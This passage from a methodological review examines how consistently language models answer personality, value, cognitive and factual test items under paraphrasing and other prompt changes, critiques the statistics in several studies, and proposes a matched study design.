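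The neuropsychological tests did less well on this check. Haznitrama and colleagues compared each test with another benchmark that should require the same ability. The correlation was 0.43 for spatial working memory and 0.24 for card sorting, and neither was significant with ten models. The picture matrices showed the desired pattern, correlating at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and at only 0.09 with general benchmarks. But the 0.87 comes from six models, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.99. The combined score on all three tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 general benchmarks, so the battery as a whole may measure little that those benchmarks don't already.

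Freiesleben thinks researchers should write down the expected relations before they write the test. He calls the resulting structure a nomological network, a term Cronbach and Meehl introduced in 1955. He suggests starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model of human abilities, which has narrow tasks such as continuing a series at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning above them, and the general factor at the top. A test of reasoning should then combine several tasks, correlate with tests of working memory, and be largely unrelated to tests of emotional intelligence.

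This theory describes people, and Freiesleben accepts that abilities may relate differently in models. He still considers it the best place to start, because readers will understand "reasoning" as they do for people. If the results contradict the theory, either the test or the theory may be wrong, and he advises doubting the test first. For example, reasoning and working memory are correlated in people, but in the Wechsler results most of the 2024 models scored near the top of the scale on Digit Span and at the bottom on Matrix Reasoning. Before concluding that these abilities are separate in models, a researcher should consider that Digit Span no longer required memory and that Matrix Reasoning required the model to read images.

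Freiesleben rejects a stricter standard from the psychologist Denny Borsboom, under which a test is valid only if the ability exists and causes the scores. He doubts that researchers can yet identify something as complex as reasoning inside a model. For theory of mind, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) have begun to look for such causes in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*. In a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, they found a group of internal components that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. These components responded similarly to stories about false beliefs, stories about outdated photographs, and problems without any natural language. The study does not rule out that the model also has mechanisms specific to beliefs. But a correct answer to a false-belief story at least partly reflects a more general skill, so a tester who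 calls the score "theory of mind" claims more than the test can show.

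## Factual knowledge questions

With factual questions, testers can measure consistency and accuracy separately. They usually ask for the same fact in several wordings, formats or languages.

### ParaRel

The method comes from *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a test set called ParaRel. The researchers tested early language models such as BERT, which fill in a missing word. For example, a model should complete both "Homeland premiered on ..." and "Homeland originally aired on ..." with "Showtime". ParaRel has 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, but the researchers measured consistency only on the 31 relations with a single right answer. A relation such as "shares a border with" is unsuitable because a model could answer Albania for Greece in one wording and Bulgaria in another, and both answers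 would be right.

The consistency score is the percentage of pairs of wordings that get the same answer. BERT-large scored 61.1%. Its accuracy in one standard wording was 48.1%, but it was right in every wording for only 29.5% of the facts. A baseline program that always gives the most common answer for a relation was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate.

BERT-large answered at least one wording correctly for 65.7% of the facts. For about 36% of all the facts (65.7 − 29.5), whether it was right depended on the wording.

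### Four possible outcomes

The table returns to the question about the capital of Australia, this time in five wordings.

| Outcome | Example answers | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Stable and right | Canberra five times | The model has the fact and can retrieve it, or its default answer happens to be right |
| Stable and wrong | Sydney five times | The model has learned an error, or falls back on a default answer |
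| Unstable and sometimes right | Canberra, Sydney, Canberra, Canberra, Melbourne | The model has the fact but can't always retrieve it, or it is guessing |
| Unstable and always wrong | Sydney, Melbourne, Perth, Sydney, Brisbane | The model probably lacks the fact, though another wording might still retrieve it |

The tester can distinguish between the two explanations for a stable answer by asking the same question about other countries. A model that relies on a default, such as naming the largest city, will also get the capitals of Canada and Turkey wrong.

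### Benchmark questions in other words

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini paraphrase about 53,000 multiple-choice questions five times each. The questions came from six benchmarks, some of which test reading or common sense as well as knowledge. On average, the 34 models tested gave the same answer to the original and all five paraphrases for about 70–85% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. The models' ranking hardly changed, but most models did worse on the paraphrases. On MMLU, which covers 57 school and university subjects, 28 of the 34 did worse.

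Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were also more consistent (r = 0.79). Among smaller models the relationship was reversed (r = −0.51). Lunardi and colleagues suggest that weak models repeat an answer because they barely understand the question. A simpler explanation is that some small models may have always chosen the same option number, which would make them look perfectly consistent because the options never changed order. Six small models had almost identical scores on every benchmark, between 22% and 27%, as they would if they did this. If so, the other 28 models gave the same answer every time to only about 64–82% of the questions.

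Free-text questions avoid this problem. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, and TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. They turned off random sampling and graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The table shows three of the models. The majority verdict is the most frequent grade across all wordings of a question.

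| Model and test | Correct in original wording | Correct by majority verdict | Majority verdict differs from original | At least two different verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 75.1% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 19.8% | 16.3% | 19.1% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 56.6% | 56.3% | 16.4% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, SimpleQA | 1.1% | 0.6% | 21.8% | 47.2% |
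| Qwen3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9% | 16.9% | 23.1% | 39.2% |

GPT-4.1's accuracy on SimpleQA barely changed, although the verdict on its answers varied for almost a third of the questions, because gains and losses cancelled out. A verdict can also change between a wrong answer and no answer. Most of Qwen3 1.7B's changes must have been of this kind, because it was almost never right on SimpleQA. The verdicts don't show whether a model repeats the same wrong answer, because two different wrong answers, such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne", are both marked incorrect.

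### Whether inconsistency means ignorance

Faghih and colleagues treat a correct answer to at least one wording of a question as a sign that the model has the knowledge. This standard is too lenient when a question has few plausible answers. A model that guesses at random between two candidate answers will be right at least once in six wordings 98% of the time.

In the same study, when models paraphrased each SimpleQA question before answering it, the share of right answers rose for six of seven models. For GPT-3.5 it rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but the share of wrong answers also rose, from 39.5% to 68.2%. This was mostly because the model declined fewer questions. Of those it attempted, it got 19% right without paraphrasing and 15% with it.

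In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a model that fails to answer a question lacks the fact, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it in the article. They counted it as known only if the model answered each of four questions correctly in most of its gradable replies. The questions asked about the fact in both directions (where did Oasis play their first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?), with two wordings for each.

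GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts. They still failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them without reasoning, and 11–12% with it. In models built for it, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that the model had encoded but could not otherwise recall, compared with at most 20% of those the model had not encoded.

The definitions create part of this gap, since a fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds at one of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. A model with an independent 93% chance of passing each question would pass all four only 75% of the time. The difference between rare and popular facts is harder to explain this way. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from little-read articles and 99.5% of those from popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the encoded facts, it directly recalled 63.3% and 84.6% respectively,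 a gap of 21 points. Models could also usually recognise the answer to a reversed question among four options even when they could not produce it, so a failed answer is weak evidence that a model lacks the fact.

Calderon and colleagues compared overall performance on wordings close to Wikipedia's text and on more natural ones, and found no significant difference in any of 104 tests. Individual answers can change while overall performance stays the same, so this finding is consistent with the results of Faghih and colleagues.

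### Errors that repeat

Consistent answers are more likely to be right, but they can still be wrong. In *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, Jacomy and Borra (2024) asked language models for the birth dates of 128 people, wording each question 32 ways. GPT-4 was right 54.4% of the time overall and 90.8% of the time when all 32 answers matched. Falcon-7B, a much weaker model, gave the same date all 32 times for 20 people, but was right about only one of them.

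Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model makes in its most likely answer and repeats in all 15 random samples. As Qwen and Llama models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Each question was worded the same way in every sample, so some of the repeated errors might have changed if the question had been paraphrased.

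Methods that look for mistakes by comparing samples will miss errors that don't vary between samples. Tan and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a method rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one (0.5 is no better than guessing). For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, one such method scored 0.88 on errors that varied and 0.46 on errors that didn't.

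Llama 3.1 70B repeatedly made the same error as Qwen2.5 14B on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen made a repeated error. Mistakes that are common in the training text are therefore unlikely to explain most of these errors, because different models would tend to share them. However, the overlap may also be low because the larger Llama model has learned more of the right answers. Testing a second model from another developer can expose errors that repeating the question would not.

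### Neutral sentences and neighbouring facts

A tester can also change the text around a question instead of rewording it. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, put a neutral sentence before each question. For example, a remark that artists can release an EP in any year of their career might come before "What EP did Rosalía release in 2019?" They sampled 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, then measured how much the distribution of answers shifted. On SimpleQA, the size of the shift separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.79 for repeating the question and 0.77 for paraphrasing it. On statistics questions from MMLU, the shift's AUROC was 0.60, only slightly better than guessing.

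A model's answers can be inconsistent even when the shift is small. A model that answers "Canberra" half the time and "Sydney" half the time, both with and without the extra sentence, would show no shift.

Wu and colleagues also sorted the questions into "mastered", "brittle", "biased" and "unlearned" groups, which resemble the outcomes above. They averaged results over 16 models and split the questions at the median, so "mastered" means only that models did better and shifted less than on the typical question.

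In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) began with 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading text to the prompt, accuracy fell to 33.8%. For example, the model had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it switched to Jacob Palis when other agents in the conversation agreed on that answer.

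They then tested whether knowledge of related facts, such as other details of Viana's career, makes an answer harder to dislodge. Their score for a fact with m neighbours is

S = p × (p₁ × p₂ × ... × p_m)^(1/m)

where p is how often the model gets the fact itself right and p₁ to p_m are the same figure for its neighbours. When the prompt contained one misleading contribution, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6 points for the 35% of facts with the highest scores and by 28.8 points for the 35% with the lowest. The score therefore helps to predict which answers will hold, though even well-supported ones often gave way. This is a harsher test than a paraphrase, because the added text supplies false evidence and a person might also defer to several confident colleagues.

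### Methods for finding gaps in knowledge

Some methods try to detect directly whether a model knows an answer, for example by asking how confident it is, asking whether it needs more information, or adding the option "none of the above". In *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025) examined whether each of six such methods gives consistent results and whether the methods agree with one another. They used multiple-choice questions and open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters.

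A method for finding gaps in a model's knowledge should find the same gaps after a trivial change to the prompt. When Zhao and colleagues asked Mistral-7B whether it needed more information, adding stray spaces left 92% of the decisions unchanged, and adding one worked example left 79% unchanged. But of the questions the method marked as gaps with or without the example, it marked only 2% both times. Overall agreement was high only because the method rarely found gaps. Zhao and colleagues think the model copied the "No" reply shown in the example.

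The methods often gave conflicting results. For Mistral-7B, the confidence question and the "none of the above" option led to the same decision on 54% of MMLU questions but only 7% of questions from a test of common sense. Agreement that low probably means one method indicated gaps on almost every question and the other on almost none. A claim that a model "doesn't know" 30% of a subject therefore depends heavily on the method and its threshold.

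### The same fact in several languages

A model may answer a factual question correctly in English but not in another language. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested 30 models on the same trivia in six languages and found that several with more than 20 billion parameters still did noticeably better in some languages than in others. Training for accuracy does not fully solve this. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) compared training methods using 60,000 facts in 12 languages. The method with the highest accuracy on questions like those in training did not have the highest consistency.

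Simple agreement between languages can be misleading for true-or-false claims, because two wrong answers to the same claim always match and so count as consistent. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) therefore uses only the claims that a model judges correctly in English and reports the share that it also judges correctly in the other language.

This score needs a baseline. Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions correctly in English and 60% in Swahili. If every question it gets right in Swahili is one it also gets right in English, the score is 60/80, or 75%. If success in one language is unrelated to success in the other, the score is 60%, the same as its accuracy in Swahili. Only the part above 60% shows that the model uses shared knowledge in the two languages.

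Testers need to translate open-ended answers in different languages before comparing them. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) translated all answers into English so that "München" and "Munich" would match.

### Facts that change and web search

The right answer to a question such as "Who is the prime minister of Japan?" may change between March and June. Testers have to update the answer key before a retest, or they will mistake a correct new answer for an error. The simplest solution is to put a date in the question or use only facts that cannot change, as Xu and colleagues did. *LiveNewsBench* (2026), a test based on recent news, labels each question by whether its answer may change within a year, in the next few years, or probably never.

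Web search gives a model access to new facts, but it also adds variation. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) compared results for the same queries two months apart. Only 18% of the web pages in Google's AI Overviews appeared both times, compared with 45% for ordinary Google results. On questions that called for "yes", "no" or "neither", up to 27% of the AI systems' answers changed within five minutes and up to 28% within 24 hours. The similar figures suggest that most of these changes came from run-to-run variation rather than from news.

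Answers to simple factual questions were much more stable. Five AI search systems named the capitals of 249 countries and territories, and their only mistake was that AI Overviews gave Atlanta as the capital of Georgia. GPT-4o, which could answer with or without searching, answered all the questions about capitals without searching. But it also said that the boxer Ricky Hatton was alive when news outlets had already reported his death.

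Searching does not ensure a current answer either. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) asked models about facts that had changed after their training. The models often answered from the short extracts in the search results without opening the pages, and those answers were outdated more often than answers given after opening them. To measure what a model has retained from training, the tester should therefore switch search off. To measure a product with search, the tester should repeat each question on the same day and save the pages the product cites.

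### Faulty paraphrases and graders

As with personality items, a paraphrase can change a question's meaning, so a model's answers may differ without being inconsistent. "Warsaw" answers "Where was Marie Curie born?" but not "Which country did Marie Curie come from?" How often paraphrasing changes the meaning depends on the model that writes the paraphrases. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026) reports a manual check of 50 paraphrases per model, in which 96% of those by GPT-OSS 20B kept the meaning, compared with 78% of those by a small Qwen3 model and 62% of those by Gemma 3 27B.

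Even a low rate of faulty paraphrases adds up when each question has several. Faghih and colleagues had people check about 1,250 pairs of questions. Depending on the dataset, the checkers judged 92–98% of the pairs to have the same meaning. If each question had five paraphrases and errors were independent, 10–34% of questions would have at least one faulty paraphrase. Not every fault changes the answer, and a stricter check did not alter the study's conclusions, but the possible error is large compared with the instability in the table above.

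Choosing only very safe paraphrases also has a drawback, because they may barely change the question. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that two Qwen3 models kept the meaning in more than 98% of their paraphrases, but mostly by nearly copying the question. The researchers trained their own paraphrasing models to find wordings that make other models fail. GPT-5 failed on at least one of five such paraphrases for 12% to 26% of the questions it had answered correctly, depending on the dataset and the paraphrasing model. With a single paraphrase, it failed on 4.5% to 10%. These wordings were deliberately difficult, so ordinary users would probably see fewer failures.

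Graders can also make a model look inconsistent by treating equivalent answers as different. A program that compares raw text will count "1950-03-12" and "She was born on 12 March 1950" as a mismatch. Jacomy and Borra extracted the dates from the replies before comparing them, which made the GPT models look considerably more consistent.

Language models handle such differences better, so most recent studies use them as graders. Calderon and colleagues found that graders based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 98.2% of answers. But verdicts can depend on how the grader's instructions are worded. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports low agreement when researchers reworded the instructions. However, annotators rated the equivalence of the rewordings at only 76 out of 100, so some may have differed in meaning.

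Suppose a grader makes independent mistakes on 2% of answers. If a model gives the same answer to six wordings of a question, there is an 11% chance that the six verdicts will not all match. To avoid this, the tester can group the answers that mean the same thing and then grade each group once. Grouping also shows whether a model that is always wrong keeps giving the same wrong answer.

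## Comparing consistency across the four kinds of test

Models seem more consistent on questions with a correct answer than on questions about themselves or their values. The published figures can't confirm this, because researchers measure consistency differently for each kind of test. PERSIST reports standard deviations of personality ratings, Khan and colleagues report shifts in average opinions, and Lunardi and colleagues report the share of benchmark questions that a model answers the same way in every wording.

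The changes made to the tests also differ. Paraphrasing a personality item should not change the answer, but replacing the opaque bag in a false-belief story with a transparent one should. *From Prompts to Constructs* nevertheless lists both kinds of failure together as oversensitivity to prompts. A fair comparison would make the same changes to every kind of test and use the same models. Two studies partly do this.

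### The same changes to objective and belief-style questions

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, gave six tests to models from four families (Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen). The three tests with an answer key were MMLU, the science questions of ARC, and CulturalBench-Easy, which asks for facts about cultures. The three without one were the Political Compass Test, ValueBench (a collection of value statements), and items from the World Values Survey. The models ran at temperature 0 and had to choose one labelled option for each item.

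The researchers made seven kinds of change to the prompts. For each item and kind of change, they calculated

C = variants with the most common answer / all valid variants

A score of 1 means that every variant received the same answer. The table shows the averages.

| Change | Keyed tests | Tests without a key |
|---|---|---|
| Option order | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout, such as spacing and separators | 0.873 | 0.743 |
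| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Average | 0.849 | 0.787 |

The tests without an answer key were less stable under every kind of change, but two thirds of the overall gap comes from option order and layout. For the four changes to words or spelling, average consistency is 0.94 for tests with a key and 0.92 for those without. The paraphrases reworded the instruction rather than the question, so they are a milder test than rewording a personality item.

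Because variants of the same item are not independent, Kamal and colleagues used a generalised estimating equation, a form of regression for grouped data, to estimate how likely a variant is to get the item's most common answer. This likelihood differed significantly between keyed and unkeyed tests (χ² = 256, p ≈ 10⁻⁵⁷), as did the effect of each kind of change (χ² = 175, p ≈ 3 × 10⁻³⁵).

Such tiny p-values are good evidence of a gap between these six tests, but much weaker evidence about keyed and unkeyed tests in general. The analysis groups the variants of each item, but does not account for the grouping of items within tests. With only three tests of each kind, an exact two-sided permutation test that counted each test once could not give a p-value below 0.10.

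For Gemma, Llama and Mistral, the kind of change had a larger statistical effect on every unkeyed test than on any keyed one. Qwen was an exception, with the largest effect on ARC (χ² = 1,007) and the smallest on the Political Compass Test (χ² = 173). The paper's summary of the six tests repeats Gemma's values, so this exception appears only in the appendix. The χ² values also grow with the number of items, so they don't measure effect size alone.

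The option-order score of 0.328 needs particular caution because it is lower than random answers would produce on average. With four options, random answers would average 0.53 across four rotated orders and about 0.36 across all 24 possible orders. The lower score suggests that the answers changed systematically with the order. This would happen if the models nearly always chose the same position, or if they always chose the same content and the researchers compared the letters without converting them back. Kamal and colleagues describe this conversion for substituted labels, but not for shuffled options. Without the option-order results, the gap between the two groups shrinks from 6.2 to 4.6 points.

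Reordering changed other models' answers much less, at least on objective questions. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), ten model versions with a requested temperature of 0 changed 113 of 500 answers after reordering, compared with 26 when the prompt stayed the same. Thirteen other versions, tested without a requested temperature, changed two of 645 answers after reordering. The two groups contain different models, so the temperature setting may not explain the difference. Kamal and colleagues name their models only by family, so it is hard to tell whether those models were unusually sensitive.

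### Different checks for different dimensions

*Quantifying AI Psychology* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covered more of psychology but did not use the same check throughout. It tested nine models from 2023 and 2024, including ChatGPT, GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mixtral, on 13 data sets covering personality, values, emotion, theory of mind and motivation. These models are now several generations old.

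Of the four kinds of test compared here, the benchmark covers personality, values and part of cognitive ability. It does not contain a standard intelligence test. Li and colleagues list intelligence as a sixth dimension, but they only discuss how to measure it and ran no experiments on it. None of the 13 data sets tests general factual knowledge.

| Area | What the researchers compared | Statistic | Range across models |
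|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five personality | Items for the same trait | Standard deviation on a five-point scale | 0 to 1.50 |
| Cultural orientation | Items for the same dimension | Standard deviation on a seven-point scale | 0 to 4.24 |
| Moral choices, clear | A choice between A and B, and a yes-or-no question | Match rate | 0.85 to 1.00 |
| Moral choices, ambiguous | The same | Match rate | 0.54 to 0.86 |
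| Emotional intelligence | Positions of the right option | Standard deviation of accuracy | 0.01 to 0.12 |
| False beliefs | Orders of the options | Match rate | 0.30 to 1.00 |
| Motivation | "Can" and "cannot" versions of six statements | Weighted kappa | −0.08 to 0.97 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models are consistent on tasks that require reasoning, while their answers to preference questions vary. But the variation they describe is between different models, which can disagree about every preference even if each one answers consistently.

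The statistics in the table are not comparable either. The personality statistic measures whether a model gives similar ratings to different items, without repeating any question. ChatGPT, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B all scored 3.00 for extraversion with a standard deviation of 0, which is possible only if they answered 3 to every item. Li and colleagues describe Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B as having "human-level stability", but a model that answered 3 regardless of the item would get the same result.

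Another weakness of match rates is that they count two failures on the same item as a match. In one false-belief task, where somebody moves an object while the main character is away, Mistral 7B solved 5% of the items but had a perfect match rate of 1.00.

The moral choices are the most useful part of the study for this comparison because both sets of scenarios used the same format, models and change. In one clear scenario, a surgeon can follow the guidelines or make a critical mistake. In one ambiguous scenario, a driver who has hit a deer can leave it injured or kill it. The average match rate was 96% for the clear scenarios and 76% for the ambiguous ones. Ambiguity alone can therefore produce a 20-point gap, three times the gap Kamal and colleagues found between keyed and unkeyed tests.

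### Removing chance agreement

Different formats also produce different amounts of agreement by chance. *None of the Others* (2025) corrects accuracy for the number of options using the formula for Cohen's kappa, setting chance at 1/M for M options so that random answers score 0. The same correction works for agreement between runs. But models rarely choose all options equally often, so the choice of baseline can decide which test looks steadier.

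Suppose a model answers 100 easy four-option factual questions twice. It gets six wrong each time and repeats only one mistake, so 90% of its answers are identical. It also rates 100 statements twice on a five-point scale and repeats 70% of its ratings.

| Test and baseline | Identical answers | Expected by chance | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, all four letters equally common | 90% | 25% | 0.87 |
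| Factual, answers counted as right or wrong | 90% | 89% | 0.11 |
| Rating scale, all five ratings equally common | 70% | 20% | 0.63 |
| Rating scale, 70% of ratings are 4 and the rest are 3 or 5 in equal numbers | 70% | 54% | 0.35 |

Answers on the factual test are still more consistent than on the other tests if the baseline is a respondent who picks letters at random, but far less consistent if it is a model that also gets 94% right and makes its six mistakes on random questions. A value of 0.11 means the model hardly ever repeats a mistake, although its answers are steady overall.

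The same reversal appears in the moral-choice results from Li and colleagues. In the clear scenarios, GPT-4 chose the better action 99.6% of the time, and its answers to the two question forms matched 99.1% of the time. If its accuracy was the same on both forms, we would expect a match rate of 99.2% by chance, so its corrected agreement is slightly below zero. In the ambiguous scenarios, it chose the commonsense action 65.1% of the time and its match rate was 82.9%, which gives a corrected agreement of 0.62. The correction is undefined for two of the nine models because they made no errors on the clear scenarios. Of the other seven, all but Mistral 7B look steadier on the ambiguous scenarios once chance agreement is removed.

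Only about six of GPT-4's 687 results on clear questions changed, so its lower kappa there does not mean it is less steady on them. The lower figure reflects the weakness of kappa described earlier, which appears in the calculations of Zec and colleagues once one category makes up more than about 60% of the cases. A study should therefore report the raw agreement and the frequency of each answer along with any corrected figure.

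A changed answer on a rating scale can be close to the original, unlike a changed answer to a multiple-choice question. If 20 of the 30 changed ratings in the example moved between "agree" and "strongly agree", merging those two options would raise the agreement from 70% to 90%. *Rating Roulette* (2025) uses Krippendorff's alpha, which, like weighted kappa, can give partial credit for close ratings. This is better than merging options, but the tester still has to decide how large a disagreement each step on the scale represents, and wrong answers to factual questions have no such steps.

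*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) avoids some of these choices by comparing only the overall distribution of answers to categorical, multiple-choice and rating questions in security surveys. This comparison can miss changes in individual answers that cancel each other out.

### Difficulty and training

A model's consistency can differ greatly between two tests that both have an answer key. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers collected by 53 participants in a university course. The models answered each question 50 times at a temperature of 1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave its most common answer in 89% of runs on average. On AIME, a mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, it did so in 46%.

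Chance explains little of this difference, since correcting for GPQA's four options lowers its figure only to about 0.85. AIME was harder for the model, with its most common answer right on 17% of the problems, compared with 48% on GPQA. AIME also allows many different wrong answers. Whatever the cause, this 43-point gap between two keyed tests is far larger than the gap between keyed and unkeyed tests in the study by Kamal and colleagues.

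Faghih and colleagues used the same paraphrasing method and free-text format for facts and mathematics. For GPT-3.5, the verdict on the original question differed from the majority verdict for 21.8% of the obscure facts in SimpleQA and 12.7% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K. The model got 9% of the facts and 81% of the mathematics problems right. An average over "factual" or "cognitive" tests therefore depends heavily on which tests the researcher includes and how hard they are for the model.

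Training probably explains some of why models appear more consistent on questions with right answers. Developers want a model to say "Canberra" however somebody asks for the capital of Australia, but they may not want it to hold a fixed opinion on euthanasia. Kamal and colleagues suggest that a model may treat the wording, labels or order of an opinion question as a hint about how to respond, while a known right answer limits what it can say.

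But training can also make a model's answers consistent on questions that have no answer key. Moore and colleagues compared the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 before and after the training that turns it into a chatbot. They measured how much its answers differed between related questions on one topic, on a scale from 0 to 0.46, where lower scores mean more consistent answers. After this training, the score fell from about 0.1 to 0 on women's rights but rose from about 0.2 to about 0.4 on euthanasia. Neither topic has an answer key, so consistency may depend more on whether training has settled the model's answer than on whether the question has a key.

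A consistent answer can be wrong. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's runs on a GPQA question agreed, the answer they agreed on was wrong 48% of the time. Ding points out that training on human preferences can concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be correct, though his data do not identify the cause.

### Which problems affect which tests

Some choices, such as whether the model reasons before answering, can affect results on any of the four kinds of test. The table lists problems that take a different form in each.

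| Problem | Personality | Cultural values | Cognitive ability | Factual knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance agreement | One in five on a five-point scale | Depends on the number of scale points | High with two options, near zero for written numbers | One in four with four options, near zero in free text |
| One answer dominates | Mostly middle ratings | The most accepting answer every time | Nearly every item right | Nearly every item right |
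| Near misses | A 4 becomes a 5 | A 7 becomes an 8 | Few, unless the scorer gives partial credit | Two spellings of one name |
| Response bias | Agreement with every statement | Preference for options late in the list | Preference for one option letter | Preference for one option letter |
| Missing answers | Denials of having a personality | Refusals on sensitive topics | Replies without a clear answer | "I don't know" for obscure facts |
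| Faulty paraphrases | Near-synonyms of different strength | Words with local associations | Larger numbers that add arithmetic | A broader or narrower question |
| Familiar items | Flattering answers to a known inventory | Recalled survey results | Memorised solutions | None, since recall is the aim |
| Averages that hide changes | Eight to ten items per trait | Opposite shifts in different questions | Different items failed in each run | Gains and losses that cancel out |

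No single correction works for all four kinds of test, because memorised items are a problem in some but not in others. A model that has memorised a matrix problem will answer it consistently by recall rather than reasoning, so the tester should replace the item. But when a model consistently gives the atomic number of iron from memory, it shows the knowledge that a factual test is meant to detect.

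### A matched design

To settle the question, a study would need to use the same format for every item. It could, for example, turn each item into a statement with the options "agree" and "disagree", such as "Iron has the atomic number 26" or "I am someone who strikes up conversations with strangers". Half of the factual and cognitive statements should be false, and half of the personality and value statements should be reverse-keyed, so that a model can't look consistent or correct by always agreeing.

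The tester then matches items by how sure the model is of its answer. To measure this, the tester asks each question 20 times with the same prompt and records how often the model gives its most common answer. A factual statement that scores 80% can then be paired with a personality statement that also scores 80%. For both, two runs of the same prompt should agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If two different wordings agree only 60% of the time, the change of wording has lowered agreement by 8 points beyond the effect of random sampling, and this drop can be compared between the two statements.

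The tester should match items separately for each model, since a fact that is obscure to one may be easy for another. The baseline should come from separate runs from those used for matching, because some items will have reached 80% by luck. For a strong model, only very obscure facts may match an uncertain personality item. The report should therefore also include results for unmatched items, because chatbots are less uncertain about most questions people ask them.

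All items should receive the same kinds of rewording. The paraphrases can be checked with the procedure Faghih and colleagues used. They discarded any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original, then had one language model check whether both versions asked for the same information and another check whether each implied the other. Opinion items need a further check, because replacing "often" with "regularly" may pass this procedure and still change the rating.

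Giving the same wordings to a human group helps show whether a change in answers comes from the wording or from the model. If people also change their answers between two wordings, the wordings probably differ in meaning, but if only the models change, the instability more likely comes from the models. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier work in which models reacted to wording changes that did not affect human answers. Published human retests are not enough for this comparison because they don't measure how people would react to the paraphrases. This limits the comparison in *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) between simulated respondents and a pooled human retest correlation (an intraclass correlation of 0.78).

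Moore and colleagues compared models with people on value questions. They gave 81 people all the paraphrases of selected questions and 84 others several related questions on one topic. On related questions, people's average inconsistency was 0.29 and Llama 3's was 0.19. But these scores were based on the models' probabilities for each option and on people's single answers. A model whose probability of "yes" falls from 60% to 40% therefore barely counts as inconsistent, while a person who is equally torn and switches from "yes" to "no" counts as completely inconsistent. A fairer comparison would use single answers from both, and would show people the paraphrases in separate sessions, mixed with other questions, so that they don't just repeat an answer they remember.

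The study should include at least eight tests, two of each kind. With four keyed and four unkeyed tests, the smallest possible p-value in an exact two-sided permutation test is 0.03, compared with 0.10 for three of each. If each test contributes 20 items, and each item has five wordings in two option orders with five runs on three dates, the number of queries per model is

8 × 20 × 5 × 2 × 5 × 3 = 24,000

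The pilot runs for matching would add to that. The human group would probably be the more expensive part, since anyone who saw every variant would have to answer 1,600 questions. A practical compromise is to give each person all the variants of only a few items from each test.
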